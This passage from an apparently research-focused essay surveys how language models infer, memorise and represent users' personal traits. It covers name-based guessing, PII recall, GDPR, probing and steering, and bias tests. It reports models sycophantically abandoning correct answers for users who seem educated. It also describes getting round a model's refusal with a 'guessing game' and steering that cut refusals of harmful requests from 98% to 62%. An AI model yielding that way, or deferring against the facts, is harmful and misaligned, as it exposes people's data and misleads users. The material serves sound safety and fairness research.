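| Place of education | 60% | 10 | Little beyond the country |

A model could mostly guess gender, native language, languages spoken and citizenship from a name alone. It could guess sexual orientation and the number of people killed from base rates. Eye colour, hair colour and facial hair are less clear, since a Portuguese name, for example, makes brown eyes more likely but not certain. Only awards and education seem to require information about the person, and the figures for those two are based on a combined total of thirteen people.

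Staufer and Morehouse considered whether GPT-4o was just naming the most common value. If so, it should have been wrong about people with blue eyes, but its accuracy stayed fairly high for them, which the researchers found hard to explain as naive guessing. The two-letter hint could explain it, because a model that has to complete "eye color is bl" will write "blue" whoever the person is. The random openings always contained at least one vowel, so "bl" could only have come from the participant's own answer. The scoring did subtract a baseline for "this person", but it gave more weight to how often a value came up, so the correction may well not have removed the hint's effect.

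GPT-4o did much worse on facts that a model would have to store. It got the occupation right for 2 of 30 people, although 25 of them had seen their occupation online or put it there. It was right about 2 of 44 birth dates, 1 of 7 employers and none of 4 phone numbers.

Overall, accuracy was 60.8% for features that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. Staufer and Morehouse take this as a sign that inference from names does not fully explain the results. But some features are also easier to guess than others. Gender, for example, is easy to guess and usually online, so it raises the first figure whether or not the model has read anything about the participant. It would be more informative to compare accuracy on the same feature between participants who had seen or put it online and those who had not.

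Two other results also suggest that the models relied on the name rather than on knowledge of the individual. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who thought it didn't. Accuracy was also no higher for people with rare names (45.6%) than for people with common ones (50.0%). If a model had stored facts about these people, it should have been more accurate for rare names, which are easier to tell apart.

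In a follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) argue that one cannot tell from the output alone whether a model is drawing on memory, inference or base rates. This is true of any single answer, but comparing the answers for one real name with those for twenty well-matched invented names can show how much could be explained by what is typical of people with such names. Nobody ran that comparison for the 303 participants.

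### How far a name can carry a guess

Other work confirms that a name can reveal a lot about a person. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used models to infer people's ethnicity from their full names and places of residence. To check that the models weren't recalling published voter records, the study included voters from Alabama and South Carolina, where voter files have never been posted online. It concludes that memorisation is unlikely to explain the models' success, and notes that accuracy was higher for names that were more distinctive of a group.

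A model can produce a person's correct email address by guessing it from their name. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three models whose training text is public, so they could check which email addresses and phone numbers it contained. When asked for a person's email address, the models rarely succeeded. About 80% of the correct addresses were Gmail addresses, and most consisted largely of the person's name. The models could also reconstruct addresses that were not in their training text if the prompt revealed enough of the address.

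Luo and colleagues therefore measured overlap as the length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer, divided by the length of the answer. When they tested only cases with low overlap, recovery fell to almost nothing in all 32 languages. In the few apparent exceptions, all phone numbers, the digits were part of the email address in the prompt. The largest of these models has 13 billion weights and all are several years old, so the result is more a warning about method than a measurement of what current models hold.

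### Fame, shared names and confidence

Models respond differently when asked about people with some public presence. In June 2026, the website *Who's in the weights?* compared 13 models on 291 real people, from household names to the very obscure. Each model received a confidence score for each person, from 0 (no recognition) to 100 (certainty about who the person is).

Average confidence tended to rise with the number of times people looked someone up on Wikipedia, but the relationship was loose. Among people who were rarely looked up, the models recognised some surprisingly well and failed to recognise others. That fits the training experiments, in which the variety of descriptions mattered as well as the amount of text. Occupation made little difference, except that athletes scored lower than others of similar fame. German footballers who shared their full names with other notable people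 scored slightly lower than equally famous ones with unique names, perhaps because the name matched several people.

The models differed most in their overall confidence. One averaged about 90 across all the people, and another about 18, so the same person could count as "in the weights" for one model and unknown for another. Their rankings of people were more similar. The correlation between two models' rankings was typically about 0.65, where 1 would mean identical orders. Only the smallest model's ranking was almost unrelated to the others.

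That agreement is some evidence that the scores reflect how much text exists about each person, because a model that was indiscriminately confident would be unlikely to rank people in the same order as the other models. But a confident model can still be wrong, and the published comparison includes no invented names, so it doesn't show whether the most confident model would also have given a fictional judoka 90 out of 100.

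### Researchers who looked themselves up

In mid-2026, several AI researchers reported online that Claude Fable 5 recognised their names with web search turned off. Some described themselves as not particularly famous. One said the model listed 24 of his posts by exact title, most with the right year. Another asked about one of his papers, which had 11 citations, and got nearly all the technical details, including close paraphrases of long passages.

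These cases are self-selected, since people whom the model failed to recognise had less reason to post about it. The researchers also write on public forums that are probably well represented in training data. So the reports can't show how many people of similar standing the model would recognise, let alone how many of its users.

The 24 titles are better evidence that such recall is possible. Suppose the model would produce any given title for a matched invented researcher once in a thousand attempts, which is surely a generous estimate. A single title that it reliably gives for the real name would then provide about 10 bits of evidence, and a stereotype of an AI researcher would not be enough to produce the list. A question about the paper is slightly different because it tests what the model knows about the paper. The model may know the technical details without being able to retrieve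 them from the author's name.

Some of the weaker reports would not count for much without a comparison to similar but unknown names. In one, the model guessed with 30–40% confidence that a researcher worked in AI safety, and added a vague association with economics. It might say the same of an unknown name if most people who ask it such questions work in AI. In another, the model remarked that the user was writing from Warsaw, which suggests that his location was in the context. One researcher repeated his test through a different service, which is a useful check because it removes personal settings and notes that an ordinary chat may include.

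### When a model denies knowing someone

Several of the same researchers at first got only a response denying knowledge of the name or a refusal to guess. They got correct details only after proposing a guessing game in which mistakes didn't matter. One researcher noticed that the model's written reasoning sometimes contained information about him that the final answer left out.

One explanation is that a company may train its model to protect privacy by not discussing people who aren't public figures. Some of the reasoning that users saw described the person as a "private individual". Another explanation is that the model is trained not to invent facts. Made-up biographies are a nuisance and sometimes a legal risk, so training may penalise uncertain claims until the model withholds even correct ones. The guessing game fits this second explanation well because it removes the penalty for being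 wrong, but it could also get round a privacy rule if the model treats a game as harmless.

A model with only a faint association for a name may call the person a "private individual" because it recalls so little about them, so the phrase doesn't establish whether the model knows the person.

A model may decline to discuss an obscure person because it was trained not to invent facts or because it was trained to protect privacy. An experimenter could test these explanations by asking about obscure people and equally obscure villages, beetles and out-of-print novels, matched on how strongly the model favours the true facts when it guesses. If training against invention is responsible, the model should decline all of them at similar rates. If it discusses the beetles but declines the people, privacy training is more likely. The experimenter could also compare types of fact, because privacy training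 should make the model withhold a home address more often than the title of a published article, even when it favours the true answer equally strongly for both. Refusals to name the author of an unsigned text are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

A third possibility is that the name fails to trigger recall at first, as with the "unknown entity" signal in Gemma, and a longer exchange supplies enough extra cues for the model to recall the facts. This explanation needs no special rule about people, but it doesn't fit the case of the researcher whose details appeared in the reasoning, because the model had already recalled them.

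In an audit, a plain "I don't know" is thus weak evidence that the weights hold nothing about a person. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on text containing inserted biographies and found that they were much less accurate when a question gave only the person's name than when it also gave other facts about the person. It treats every test of memorisation as a lower bound on what the model has memorised. Encouraging the model to guess raises that bound, but it also produces more guesses based on the typical person with that name, so the auditor has to test the twins in the same way.

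### Do the weights contain personal data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to see, correct and erase personal data about them. Anyone who wants their data removed from a language model needs to know whether those rights apply to the model's weights. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that they don't, because a language model stores statistical relationships between tokens rather than personal data. Staufer reports that Denmark's authority took the same view.

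The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, disagreed in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It held that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". A company has to assess whether anyone could extract personal data from its model by means reasonably likely to be used. The assessment therefore depends on what a particular model gives out rather than on how weights store information in general.

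The dispute was still open in 2026. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, lists a June 2025 study from the University of Tübingen which concluded that language models are personal data. It also lists draft amendments from the European Commission, dated November 2025, that could make it easier to process personal data for AI. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), which introduces an essay by the law professor Douwe Korff, still described the Commission's reform package as a proposal the following year. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation. The guidelines apply the GDPR to the collection of personal data for training, including what a company must show when it relies on its "legitimate interest". They therefore cover an earlier stage than the finished weights.

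Person-specific information would help with part of this. "Speaks German," at 0.03 bits, is almost entirely a general relationship between tokens, while a birthplace at 6.6 bits is hard to describe that way. But this distinction may not matter legally. Staufer and Morehouse recommend treating any consistent output about an identifiable person as personal data, even if it is wrong or the model inferred it from the person's name. On that view, Gesine Althoff could object to a false claim about her even if the model would make the same claim about every other woman with a name like hers.

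## How models represent the kind of person they are talking to

A user who asks an assistant for comments on a draft may not give her name, but her messages still contain clues to her age, education and income, and the assistant could be blunt with her because of them. Researchers study this in models with public weights by training probes to read a user's traits from the model's activations, then steering the activations to see whether the replies change.

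### Training a probe and steering with it

To train a probe for education, a researcher needs many conversations with users whose education is known. The model processes each one, and the researcher saves its activations at one layer and one token, usually the last. That gives a list h of a few thousand numbers per conversation. For each possible label, say "school" or "university", the probe has an equally long list of weights w, and it computes

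score = w · h + b.

The probe computes a score for each label by multiplying each activation by the matching weight in w, adding up the products and adding a constant b. The label with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until the predictions match the known labels as often as possible. The researcher then counts how often the probe is right about conversations it wasn't trained on.

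Steering uses the same weights to change the activations. While the model is computing its reply, the researcher adds a multiple of w:

h′ = h + N × w.

Suppose h were only two numbers, (0.5, 2.0), and the weights for "university" were (1.0, −0.5), with b = 0. The score would be −0.5. Adding 2 × w changes the activations to (2.5, 1.0) and the score to 2.0. This shift towards "university" follows from the arithmetic alone. But if the model's reply also changes while the user's words stay the same, the model was using something in that direction. A probe alone can't establish this, because activations can contain information that the model never uses.

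In 2024, Chen and colleagues applied both methods to Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta. Real conversations are rarely labelled with the user's traits, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age group, gender, education or socioeconomic status, producing between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. Their "reading" probes used activations taken after an added prompt that asked the model about the user, and were right 94–98% of the time. Their "control" probes used activations from the end of the user's own message, and were right 91–96% of the time. When the researchers used the control probes to steer the model towards treating a user as poor, it planned cheaper trips.

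Viegas (2024), one of the researchers, asked in a talk that October whether the probes had found attributes of the user or only of the words. For example, the socioeconomic probe predicts a wealthy user when someone writes that they own a Rolls-Royce.

### The same accuracy without the model

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the same conversations without using a language model. The classifier predicts the kind of user only from which words, word pairs and short character sequences appear in a conversation. The table compares its accuracy with that of Chen and colleagues' probes.

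| Attribute | Chance | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording, trained on GPT-3.5 and tested on Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% | No data |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

All four reading probes score within the margin of error of the wording classifier, and all four control probes score below it. Garg got much the same result using only the users' messages, so the clues are in what the role-played users write.

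Garg also concludes from the last column that the classifier relies partly on the style of whichever model played the user. That fits the results for socioeconomic status, where the classifier scores 97% on Llama-2-Chat's conversations when it was trained on that model's conversations and 90% when it was trained on GPT-3.5's. It fits gender less well, because the two scores are 77% and 76%. Llama-2-Chat's role-played men and women therefore seem to be harder to tell apart by their wording, whichever conversations the classifier was trained on.

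None of this shows that Llama-2 lacks a user model. A model computes its activations from the text, so a probe can detect only what the text reveals about the user, and these role-players deliberately wrote the attribute into the text. With clues that strong, a probe would score in the high nineties whether the model was representing a teenager or only the word "homework", so the accuracy isn't evidence for either.

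Some probes do much better than the text alone. Garg measures this as a share of the room for improvement:

U = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the score from wording alone and the ceiling is the best possible score. When the task is to predict where in the world a place is, the spelling of its name gives a score of 0.61, and a probe on Llama-2-70B gets 0.91. That makes U = 0.30 ÷ 0.39, or about 0.77, so the model must be adding a good deal of geography. For the user attributes, the floor leaves only 2 to 8 points of room, and a difference of a point or two between probe and floor swings U wildly. A fair test of a user model would need conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away so easily.

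### What steering adds

Garg's objection doesn't apply to steering, because the text is identical in every condition. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* (2026) reports a simple steering test on Llama-2-Chat-13B. A user asks a primary-school maths problem, the model answers correctly, and the user then insists on a wrong answer without giving any argument. The test measured how often the model gave up its correct answer over 1,000 problems, first without steering and then with steering along a direction for education. In a follow-up, the model had made the mistake and the user was right.

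| Steering | Gives up a correct answer | Accepts a valid correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% | 24 points |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% | 2.5 points |
| Towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% | 25 points |
| Random direction, same strength | No change | 85% | About the same as with none |

The last column measures how well the model distinguishes good corrections from bad ones. Steering towards "uneducated" made it reject more of both kinds, but it was no worse at telling them apart. Steering towards "educated" made it accept nearly every correction, so it barely distinguished good from bad. Its concessions were also shortest in this condition, which suggests that it wasn't checking the answers. One commenter thought it sensible for an assistant to defer to people who probably know better, but the answer to an arithmetic problem is easy to check.

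This is good evidence for a trait response with a cause inside the model. It also partly answers Viegas. Pushing the activations towards "poor" might make the model write about cheap hotels only because the words are related, but there is no obvious word association between a university degree and the number 22.

It is less clear that the trait is education. The direction probably comes from Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations, in which the graduates may also have written more formally or confidently than the other users. If so, a model that defers to confident users would show the same results. Steering along the age and gender directions would have been a useful extra control, since a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is unlikely to correspond to anything in particular. The test also covers only one task on one old model.

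### Stereotypes against what the user says

Another way to deal with the wording problem is to train a probe on one kind of clue and test it on another. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, did this with 14,000 template-based conversations and three open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated user begins with an introduction that may mention an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. The user then makes six requests about food, drinks, hobbies or what to say to friends who joke about some character trait. The items in these requests are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotyped, such as miso soup for an Asian user and beer for a man.

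The probes were trained only on the introductions, none of which mentioned miso soup. Introductions that mentioned no trait were labeled "no information". A classifier trained on the wording of the same introductions could not connect miso soup with being Asian, so if a probe makes that connection, the connection must come from the model.

When users hadn't mentioned their race, the probe for Gemma classified the user as "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The readings are noisy, though. The probes for both models drifted towards "child" when the user had given no hint of age, and some of Gemma's other readings grew more random as neutral conversations went on. The researchers also took the activations after inserting a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is", and the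 model may have inferred race only because that sentence prompted it to.

When users asked directly about their own race or another trait, no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time, but indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation that mentioned stereotypically Asian items, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture". Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, although the user had never mentioned any country.

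In the hardest cases, the user stated one identity and then mentioned items that stereotypes link to another. Llama mostly kept to the stated identity, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. The stereotyped items affected Gemma much more. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe predicted the stereotyped group 56–74% of the time and the stated one 24–39% of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

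Neplenbroek and colleagues could largely undo this by steering towards the identity the user had stated. Afterwards, the model considered that group the most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. When the user had stated no identity, steering towards "no information" worked badly, and the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. As the researchers increased N, the answers became less coherent until they consisted only of the group's name. The direction therefore seems to promote the group's name as well as any representation of the user, which is close to Viegas's worry.

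A user's choice of soup can outweigh her stated identity within six messages, so the user model must depend heavily on cues in the context. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* (2025) tested this more directly on Llama 3.2 3B, using conversations in which one user takes over from another of a different age. In one, a child asks about dinosaurs until his mother sits down at the computer. The age probe switched almost at once when the text announced the change, but took up to two turns on average when it didn't. The study is small, with 48 conversations, and its probes were trained on the role-played conversations in which wording alone gives 98% accuracy for age, so they may have been reacting only to the words of the latest message. A commenter raised a similar concern about leakage from the topic.

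In either case, the reading depended on the new cues, not on who had started the conversation. This kind of user model therefore stays consistent for a returning user only to the extent that she writes as she did before.

### Reading the model's guess about a user

A model's guess about a user can be wrong and still affect its replies. Probes trained on users' true traits may miss a mistaken guess, because they learn to find the true trait in the activations. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures what it calls a revealed belief. The researchers add a question whose answer depends on the trait, such as what to wear to a friend's wedding. If the model recommends a dress, another model marks the reply as assuming the user is a woman. Averaging over several replies and several versions of the marking question gives a probability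 for each possible value of the trait. "Belief" here means only that the replies fit one assumption about the user better than others.

The researchers then trained a copy of the language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the original's activations. They pasted the activations into the decoder's input in place of a row of dummy tokens, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The training data covered 80 categories of user attribute, with between 3 and 20 values each. A typical example pairs a hidden instruction that the user exercises a few times a month with the user's question about how many calories to eat. The decoder got activations only from the user's question, so it couldn't read the hidden instruction directly. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 79,000 examples remained after the researchers removed those in which the replies didn't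 fit the intended trait.

Choi and colleagues also tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose users had filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on the users' actual genders did. So the decoder tracks the model's guess more closely than it tracks the user's actual gender. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, asking gave the right gender in only 26% of cases with an open question and 6% with multiple choice, compared with 47% for the decoder. The researchers suspect that asking becomes less reliable as models improve. All the scores for actual gender are low, given that a coin toss would be right about half the time, but ordinary conversations contain only weak clues to gender.

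The decoder raises a version of Garg's problem. It is itself a language model, so it might recover the user's words from the activations and make its own inference, which would often agree with the original model's because both started with the same weights. The best evidence against this comes from an experiment that kept the text fixed. The researchers identified neurons that push the model's replies towards a particular country (14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea) and artificially raised their activity. As the model's answers about the user's country shifted towards France, the decoder's answers shifted with them fairly closely, although it had not been trained on such interventions. A decoder that only reconstructed the user's words should have missed the change.

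Other steering experiments showed that a decoder can read traits accurately without being a reliable tool for changing the model's behaviour. A decoder given activations from a single middle layer read traits about as well as one given activations from every layer. But when the researchers used the decoders to work out how to change the activations, only the all-layer version reliably changed the model's behaviour. Changes based on the single-layer decoder altered that decoder's reading but had little effect on what the model did. Many accurate readings may therefore be of little use for explaining why an assistant is blunt.

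The model also may not have a single settled guess about the user to read. When the researchers asked Llama to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about. They found two requests that worked for gender in the 8B model, a Wikipedia-style summary and an obituary, but for other traits, and for the 70B model, every request they tried was heavily biased. Perhaps the model often represents only some clues about the user, and forms a guess when a request calls for one.

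### Rewriting the guess

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, designed a method that has to read and write the same representation. One copy of the model processes a conversation, and a learned matrix A compresses 4,096 of its activations, h, into a user vector of 128 numbers, v = A h. A second copy never sees the conversation. It gets only a multiple-choice question about the user, plus the vector, which another learned matrix B adds to its activations:

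h′ = h + B v.

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives the answers the model would have given after reading the conversation. The second copy receives information about the conversation only through those 128 numbers. The researchers used about 58,000 texts, of which 27,000 were real conversations and the rest adversarial prompts. They asked about 13 attributes, including the user's gender, continent, emotional state and whether their intentions are benign.

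Probes trained on explicit statements about the user did poorly on natural conversations. Following Neplenbroek and colleagues, the researchers trained probes on prompts that began with an introductory cue about the user. The Llama probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 there and 0.72 on the explicit cues. These probes had an advantage, because the "right" answers in the natural conversations were the model's own multiple-choice answers, which the probes had also been trained on. Even so, the fall from 0.99 to 0.43 is a strong reason not to assume that a model represents "I am a woman" in the same way as it represents a woman who hasn't mentioned her gender.

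Steering with the user vector worked much better than steering with raw activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing the vector from one value of an attribute towards another changed 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 21% for a push of the same size on the raw activations and 13% for a random push. It wasn't very precise, since it also changed 37% of answers about the other 12 attributes. The method was trained on the same kind of question, so these results don't show how much the vector matters in an ordinary chat.

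Refusals are a better test. Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% when the researchers pushed the user vector from "adversarial" towards "benign" without changing the requests. Pushing it from "female" to "male" had about as little effect as a random push, so merely disturbing the activations doesn't explain the drop. Holmov and colleagues conclude that refusal depends partly on who the model takes the user to be. That is plausible, but the direction may not be specific to the user. It is nearly the same as the directions from sceptical to trusting, from hostile to conversational, and from low to high tolerance of errors. Pushing along it might also make the request itself look harmless, which would lower refusals without changing how the model represents the user.

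Most of the user vector is the same for everyone. The cosine similarity between a typical vector and the average was about 0.9 in all three models the researchers studied. Squaring this shows that about 81% of a typical vector's squared length lies along the average, and only 19% distinguishes one user from another. The average vector corresponds to a European man with a middle income, no particular politics and benign intentions, though only the intentions can be read from it with high confidence. Holmov and colleagues call this profile the default user. It may be partly an artefact, because the activations of such models tend to point in similar directions whatever the text is about.

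### Categories and individuals

The 19% that differs between users might look like a place to find an individual. But the method can find only what its 13 questions ask about. Multiplying the number of possible answers to each gives 2,799,360 combinations. If they were all equally common, a perfect reading of all 13 attributes would provide

log₂(2,799,360) ≈ 21.4 bits

of information about a user. Picking one person out of 8.2 billion takes about 32.9 bits, so on average some 2,900 people would share each combination. Several of the attributes, such as being stressed or frustrated, can also change in an afternoon. Adding more attributes would eventually narrow the description to one person, but like the beekeeping anaesthetist's, it would still be only a very detailed type.

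The decoders are more flexible, because a researcher can ask them anything, including the user's name. But Choi and colleagues trained theirs on broad categories, not on identifying particular people. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) instead train an encoder and a decoder to predict a model's behaviour from compressed activations, which doesn't require a list of user traits. Still, compression favours information that improves many predictions, and a representation of one essayist would improve very few.

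If a model had a separate representation of Hester Quillane, a probe for education would not detect it and would only label her "university". Researchers found the entity cells in Qwen by searching for them one name at a time. A similar search for a user would need conversations labelled by person, with Quillane's drafts in one group and those of several equally practised essayists in the other. Researchers would train the probe on drafts about canals, then test whether it could pick out her complaint about the buses.

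Quillane's long sentences might be enough to identify her, so the researchers would also have to test a wording classifier like Garg's on the same task. If the probe did better than the classifier, they could repeat the comparison on an older model whose training text ended before she published anything. Only the newer model could have learned about her, though both would process the same prose. The probe's advantage over the classifier should then be larger in the newer model for Quillane, with a smaller increase for essayists who have never published.

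Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, suggests starting from the model's internal features instead of a label. Researchers would collect the features that are active across an author's writings and treat them as the model's representation of that author. For Quillane, these would include features for canals, irony and subordinate clauses, but other ironic writers about waterways would share most of them. The researchers would have to remove the shared features, then steer the model with the rest and see whether the assistant began to treat a stranger's draft as Quillane's.

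## How behaviour changes with names, wording and stated traits

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give for their commercial assistants. Researchers can still change the text a model receives and compare its replies. The user in these experiments is either an invented person or an anonymous volunteer, so the model can't recognise them, and any difference in treatment has to come from the cues.

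### Changing one thing at a time

In the request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and ChatGPT sometimes suggests projects for one and sometimes for the other. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) use this request in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* to explain how OpenAI tests whether a user's name affects the replies. They keep the request the same, change the stored name, for example from Anthony to Ashley, and generate replies for many male and female names.

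A single pair of replies is almost worthless. If ChatGPT chooses each meaning half the time whatever the name, then a quarter of all pairs will give Ashley the nursery and Anthony the circuits, which looks like a stereotype. Another quarter will do the opposite. The researchers therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the stereotyped ones. If p is the probability that a woman's name gets education projects, and q is the same probability for a man's name, the result is

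p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q.

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, 30% of pairs fit the stereotype and 20% reverse it, so the name makes a 10-percentage-point difference. An experimenter needs nearly 400 replies for each group of names to have a good chance of detecting a difference that size by the usual statistical standards, so the three replies that a user and two friends can compare are far too few.

### What a first name changes

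OpenAI replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations under different names and had GPT-4o compare the replies. When the prompt stated which group had received each reply, GPT-4o labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after the researchers swapped the groups. They then withheld this information and had GPT-4o match each reply to the group a stereotype would suggest. With this change, its ratings for gender agreed well with those of human raters.

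The effects were small. According to the full version of *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 random chats and fewer than 1 in 100 on particular tasks, for every model except the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Requests for a story produced the most stereotypes. The quality of GPT-4o mini's replies didn't differ significantly by gender or race. Style differed slightly. GPT-4o judged that the reply to the woman's name used more everyday language in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Human raters agreed only loosely with GPT-4o about which replies were simpler, so the 53% figure may be too high.

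An effect of this size can matter across millions of users, but Ashley would never notice it, and it couldn't explain an assistant that is always blunt with one person. ChatGPT also had the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time. Harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from saved memory as when it came from custom instructions.

Names are also a rough way to signal a group. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test that replaces names with characteristics such as having wrinkles, notes that people don't always read a distinctive name as the researcher intends. A more basic problem is that a model may receive "Emily" as one token and "Emilee" as two, as Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) point out in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*. They checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against the vocabularies of 12 models. Among the more common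 names, 49.8% of men's names were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 25.7% of women's. The figure was 47.2% for names typical of White voters and 17.6% for names typical of Black voters. Differences in how common or long the names are explained only part of these gaps.

Experiments that compare typical White and Black names therefore also partly compare single-token names with names split into several tokens. To test whether this difference affects a model's internal processing, Nayeem and Rafiei paired single-token names with two- or three-token names from the same group, of similar length and frequency. They put each name into prompts about a fellowship, a job, a loan or a medical assessment, and measured the probability of words such as "excellent" or "worried" at a middle layer. With single-token names, the model gave an average of 2 to 3 percentage points more probability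 to words that fitted the task, such as praise for the fellowship and concern for the medical assessment.

The effect was large in Qwen, small in Llama and inconsistent in Ministral. By the final layer it had weakened for fellowships and reversed for jobs and medical assessments, so the experiment doesn't show that people with fragmented names get worse answers. The researchers also couldn't check how often each name appeared in the models' training text. But the effect does mean that two names can match in gender, ethnicity and popularity and still differ as inputs, so Hester Quillane's twins would ideally have names that split into tokens the same way hers does.

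A model can also associate a name with a stereotype without applying that stereotype to a user. In a small test posted online in 2026, the tester gave GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 only a character's name and had them write a story. In the stories, José earned about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. When users called José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed that each had an income of $4,000 a month. The models also gave the same advice whether a request was signed Emily or Michael, but the advice changed when a user wrote "I am a woman".

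The tester then had one invented user mention Aspen and boarding school, and another mention double shifts and a flat that was hard to heat. Gemini advised them to ask for nearly the same salary, $147,500 for the first and $145,000 for the second. But when asked afterwards to guess their incomes, it put the first at $800,000 or more and the second at about $85,000. Book recommendations changed more easily. A request with a smiling emoji and a drawn-out "hii" brought more romances, and a curt one brought more science fiction and thrillers.

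The tester's explanation is that later training has taught these models not to use such guesses where doing so would look like discrimination, but still lets them use the guesses for matters of taste. That fits the results, but the salaries may have a simpler explanation. The model may have made no guess about income until someone asked for one, and the salary question already described the job. The books may also have another explanation, since an emoji suggests a light mood as well as a woman.

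### What the wording changes

People's writing style shows in their messages even when they leave out their names. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's English, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" and "our", and adjectives like "lovely". The other was direct and used "I" and "my". Human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewrites kept the original request.

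The four tested models tended to answer the women-associated version in plainer, less formal language. The difference was clearest in emails and job applications, though not every model showed it on every measure. In a further experiment, the researchers added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. The name had no significant effect on any measure, while the wording had about the same effect as before.

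Part of this difference in formality could come from friendly remarks the model adds around the text it was asked to write. In one published pair of prompts, the first asks the model to "compose an email" and the second suggests "Let's compose an email together". The reply to the second opens with an offer to help and a proposal to start with a basic structure. If the measurements include that opening, the whole reply will score as less formal even if the email itself is just as formal. Van Koevering and Field tested whether replies simply mirror the style of requests. The complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply, and much politer requests didn't get politer replies. But neither test separates the email from the conversational text around it.

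The researchers also trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B. From the first layer onwards, a probe could identify which version of a request the model had received with an accuracy above 0.96, rising to 0.988. For the gender of the sign-off name, accuracy peaked at 0.717. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because GPT-4 had put the hedges and tag questions into one version and taken them out of the other. As in Garg's objection, a word search would also separate many of the pairs. The probes also used activations averaged over the whole request, so the wording affected most of the average, while a name of one or two tokens contributed little.

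Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may be using hedged phrasing as a proxy for gender. If they were, a woman's name should have shifted the replies at least slightly in the same direction, but it didn't. The model also seems to represent the phrasing and the name largely independently. A simpler explanation is that the model responds to the hedging itself, and would respond the same way to a man who hedged.

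### Different cues for the same group

If a model sorted its users into groups and treated each group in a certain way, it shouldn't matter much how a user revealed her group. Two papers from January 2026 tested this. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether something was legal. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a first name in a saved note, a real person's earlier conversation, or a note stating the user's race. The researchers also translated the requests into African American English and compared them with the standard English originals.

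For each request, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue, then compared the pattern of these shifts across requests. The shifts had an average correlation of about 0.66 when two different cues signalled the same race, and a correlation of about 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled different races. The kind of cue mattered much more than the race. Some of the 0.98 correlation probably arises because adding a note or an earlier conversation changes the input, whoever it describes. A note unrelated to race, such as one saying that the user owns a bicycle, would have been a useful control.

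The direction of the difference between Black and White users also varied with the cue. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and type of advice, responses clearly favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another. If the direction found with most cues is taken as correct, a researcher who had used only one cue would have got it wrong about a third of the time.

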